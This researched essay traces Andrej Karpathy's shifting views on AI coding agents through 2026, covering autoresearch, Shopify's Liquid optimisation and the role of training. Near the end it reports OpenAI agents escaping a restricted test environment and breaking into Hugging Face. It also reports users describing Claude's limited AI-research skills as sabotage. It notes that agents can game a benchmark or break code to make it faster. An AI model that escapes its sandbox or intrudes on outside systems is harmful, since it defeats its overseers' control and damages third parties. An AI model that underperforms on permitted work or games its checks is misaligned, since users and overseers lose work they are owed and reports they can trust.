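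Futurum Group's *Karpathy's Thread Signals AI-Driven Development Breakpoint* reproduces more of the text. Karpathy thought he could be "10X more powerful" if he properly strung together what had become available over the past year, and he called his failure to do so a "skill issue". He listed what programmers now had to master, including agents, subagents (helpers that a main agent starts), prompts, contexts, memory, permissions and tools. Several of these were already in his April 2023 post. He described the models as "fundamentally stochastic, fallible, unintelligible and changing".

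In February 2026 he gave the models more of the credit. "Coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", he wrote in a post that Willison quoted on 26 February. He noted some caveats, but said the models now produced better work and could keep going through long tasks.

Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, drew a softer contrast two months later. He said the agents of 2025 had been helpful, though he often had to correct them. In December the pieces of code "just came out fine", and he couldn't remember when he had last fixed one. He also mentioned that he had been on a break and had more time to try things. Willison places the improvement in November, so part of Karpathy's sudden change may reflect when he had time to look. (Karpathy had an AI model write this summary and clean up the transcript, and then read the result himself.)

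The talk took place on 20 April at an event for founders. According to Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), a partner at the firm declared at the same event that 2026 was the year of agents.

Between the February post and that talk, Karpathy told the podcast No Priors that he had probably not typed a line of code since December, according to *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn't written a line of code in months* (Ma, 2026), published on 21 March. He would give one agent a whole feature to build and a second agent another feature that didn't interfere with the first, then review the results as carefully as the code required. He called his state of mind "AI psychosis", meaning a constant, nervous preoccupation with what agents might be able to do. Leaving part of a subscription unused made him anxious.

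### Karpathy's move to Anthropic

On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic, which makes Claude. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that he would work on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, and help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

In March he told No Priors that people at the leading labs have a large financial interest in the technology, and that there are "certain things you can't say" and others the organisation would like to hear. He also thought that an outsider's judgement drifts without knowledge of what the labs are working on. His own remarks from December to April are the better evidence that agents had improved, because he made them before he joined Anthropic. His later remarks draw on more inside knowledge, but he has more reason to be favourable.

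On 9 June Willison quoted Karpathy's reaction to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Karpathy wrote that "working software increasingly comes out on a tap", and that he now wanted much more of it, even single-use apps. Two weeks later Wallstreetcn reported in a headline that he had welcomed Claude Tag, another Anthropic product, as the third revolution in how people interact with language models.

His longest statement of the autumn, from around 11 October, divided the world into four groups by their experience of AI, according to InternetUA's *Лише п'ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026). He roughly estimated that six billion people have barely used a language model, one to two billion occasionally use a free chatbot, 20 million use the best models for technical work, and about 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the labs. He described thousands of agents there working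 together for weeks on very large software projects. He added that he had still been typing code by hand less than a year earlier.

According to 凤凰网, Karpathy ended the post by describing the dizziness of watching a capability curve turn vertical. That is hard to reconcile with agents needing nine more years of work. But he doesn't appear to have withdrawn or replaced his ten-year estimate, and he hasn't publicly restated it.

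### Did he "completely reverse his view"?

Wiblin was referring only to the two months from October to December 2025 when he wrote that Karpathy "completely reversed his view". Readers can check this claim against the later remarks, subject by subject.

| Subject | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents for his own programming | "Not net useful" for most of nanochat | Has typed almost no code since December |
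| Quality of the code they write | "Slop" | "It works, but it is gross" |
| Compact, unusual code | Models kept returning to common patterns | Models could not simplify his microGPT project |
| Working unsupervised | Agents sometimes "go off-rails" | Agents are "like interns" and need oversight |
| Time until an agent can replace an employee | About ten years | No new estimate |

Only the first row shows a reversal, though it was large and happened as quickly as Wiblin says. On the other subjects, Karpathy repeated his criticisms or said nothing new. In March he told No Priors that the models were "still rough around the edges" and that anyone who tried to get too far ahead of them would find the whole thing "net not useful", nearly the phrase he had used about nanochat. He said talking to one was like talking to a brilliant PhD student and a ten-year-old at once.

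He was also careful about what he let agents access. In February he wrote that he was "a bit sus'd" about running OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent working on a personal computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. He built this kind of agent to run his house, but did not give it his email or calendar.

Wiblin's summary also leaves out the word "fallible", which Karpathy used in the same December post as the alien tool.

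### How autoresearch works

By early March 2026, Karpathy had released autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs experiments to improve nanochat. Five months earlier, he had found agents of little help with that project.

A person writes a file of plain English instructions, program.md, which gives the agent an objective, a way to measure it and limits on what it may change. The agent reads the training code, proposes a change and makes it. It then trains a small model and measures the validation loss, the model's error when predicting text it did not see in training. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the earlier code. It then tries another idea, and can continue all night without anyone watching.

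Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, drawing on about two decades of experience, and did not expect the system to find much. In one night it found that he had not applied weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero during training, to one group of weights. It also found better values for settings that control how the weights change at each step. These settings affect one another, so changing one can mean readjusting the others, which is tedious for a person.

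Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, applied a variant to Liquid, the software he created in 2005 to fill web page templates with data. As Willison describes it, Lütke gave a coding agent a file of instructions and a script that ran the tests and reported the benchmark scores. After two days and about 120 experiments, he had 93 saved changes. Liquid processed templates 53% faster on the benchmark and made 61% fewer requests for memory.

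The individual changes were small. One replaced a slow text search and cut the time to read a template by about 12%. Another stored the numbers 0 to 999 as text in advance, which avoided 267 memory allocations each time Liquid produced a page. Hundreds of people had worked on Liquid over 20 years without making all these improvements.

Willison thinks the experiment would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 unit tests, which are automatic checks that the software still behaves correctly. Without them, an agent could make the program faster by breaking it. The tests do not guarantee the same gain on real shops, because an agent that tries 120 changes against one benchmark will tend to keep the ones that suit that benchmark.

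This is still the loop from 2023. Lütke's version also keeps a progress file between experiments, much like the record Karpathy wanted from a "reflect" phase. The measurement in autoresearch comes after the action, while AutoGPT's self-criticism came before it.

Measurement also lets an agent make progress when most of its attempts fail. An agent that fails at 5% of its steps has only about a 0.6% chance of getting 100 in a row right. But if it makes 100 separate proposals, each with a 5% chance of helping, and a reliable test picks out the ones that help, the chance of finding at least one is about 99.4%. The failed proposals use computing time but leave the code unchanged. If the measurement is noisy, the agent will also keep some changes that scored well only by chance.

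Karpathy has again applied the idea to whole organisations, as he did with "AutoOrgs" in 2023. He told No Priors that a research organisation could be a set of text files describing everyone's role. Agents could then test different versions, such as one with fewer morning meetings.

### Better training or better prompting?

Karpathy mainly credits a change in how labs train models. In a review of 2025 that Willison quotes, he called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the new major stage of training. For example, a lab gives a model a programming task with unit tests. The model makes many attempts, software runs the tests, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the ones that passed more likely.

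Models trained this way learned to break problems into steps. They also learned to go back when an approach failed, which users had complained AutoGPT could not do.

The method needs tasks that a model can practise. Karpathy said in November 2025 that the model must be able to start again after each attempt and make a great many attempts, and that an automatic process must be able to score them. The model must also succeed sometimes, which his 2016 agents hardly ever did. A language model starts with some ability to do the task, so some of its early attempts succeed and training can reinforce them.

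Progress also depends on what the labs choose to work on. The summary of his April talk gives a rough formula in which a jump in ability depends on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. Because the factors multiply, models would improve little at a task that is easy to check but that no lab works on. His example was that GPT-4 played chess much better than its predecessor, which he attributed to a large amount of chess data that OpenAI had added to the training set.

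A more recent case supports the same conclusion. In November 2026, users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesman's reply that the company had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, "like kernel work". Kernels are the low-level programs that run on GPU chips, and in March Karpathy had called them a perfect fit for autoresearch. If Anthropic can weaken a skill through training, that skill doesn't depend mainly on the loop around the model.

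The uneven progress of 2026 also fits his account. In April he said that a leading model could reorganise 100,000 lines of code, yet might advise someone to leave the car at home and walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Models also still told the same joke as several years before, about scientists not trusting atoms because they make everything up. Anyone can put a request for advice or a joke into a loop with better instructions, so if loops and prompts had produced most of the gains, one would expect more progress on such requests.

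This argument isn't conclusive, because companies also built their best tools for programmers, and code returns error messages that help a loop make progress. Karpathy's trouble with microGPT is more direct evidence, because better prompting did not make up for what training had left out. He wanted the shortest possible program for training a language model and kept prompting a model to simplify the code further, but "it just couldn't".

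The software around the model still matters. In March, Karpathy said that when an agent failed, he usually felt he had given it poor instructions or too simple a memory. Lütke's agent would have achieved much less without its tests and script. A fair comparison would involve running a 2026 model in AutoGPT's original loop and the GPT-4 of 2023 in a modern one. In the 2023 WebShop tests, which covered part of this comparison, a better model in the same loop doubled the score.

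Training therefore probably explains most of the improvement, while prompts and tools determine how much of it a user gets. Karpathy's April 2023 forecast was right about how people would work. He now describes the context window as a program that the language model runs. To install OpenClaw, for instance, a user pastes a block of text into an agent, which inspects the computer and deals with any errors. But agents can now follow such text reliably because labs changed the models' weights. In 2023, Karpathy considered changing the weights the less straightforward way for an AutoGPT to learn.

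### The abilities missing in October 2025

Agents still lack continual learning in the sense Karpathy meant. In March 2026 he said that developers did not yet know how to keep adjusting a model's weights without damaging its other abilities, while changing the context window worked and took few resources. Developers have been finding workarounds. In an October lecture at Stanford, covered in 赵's *AI时代，每个新产品“不做Agent入口，就沦为其他Agent的数据”*, the SpaceX engineer Lee Robinson explained how a main agent passes heavy work to subagents that start with an empty context window. This makes the agent's memory seem unlimited to the user, but its weights stay the same.

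Computer use has improved, although the evidence is mixed. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚，Karpathy警告* paraphrases Karpathy's October post as saying that casual users occasionally have an agent book a flight. His team at OpenAI had failed at that task in 2016. But in his own most impressive examples, the agent doesn't operate a graphical interface. His household agent searched the home network, found the speakers and worked out how to send them commands directly. In April he repeated his 2025 complaint that putting an app online took too much clicking by hand.

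Models handle images much better than Karpathy suggested in 2025. His app MenuGen used several connected services to turn a photo of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. By April 2026 he could give the photo to Google's Gemini and get it back with the pictures added to the menu, so he concluded that his app "shouldn't exist". Speech was less advanced for ordinary users. Willison found in April that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and concluded that it ran on a much older and weaker model.

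Whether an agent can do an employee's work depends on the job. Karpathy had wanted something like an employee or an intern, and in April 2026 he said, "Right now the agents are like interns," meaning that they need supervision. One of his agents had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, so anyone who paid with a different address might not have received what they bought. The code was plausible, and only someone who understood the product would have noticed the mistake.

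Agents inside the labs could do far more by the autumn. 凤凰网 reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 research problems. Karpathy remarked that people were falling behind in checking and understanding such work. The same article says that in July OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

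Running a business is harder for agents than doing tasks with a clear right answer. Wiblin describes a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and he says models still struggle with such complex work. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but that it also might not.
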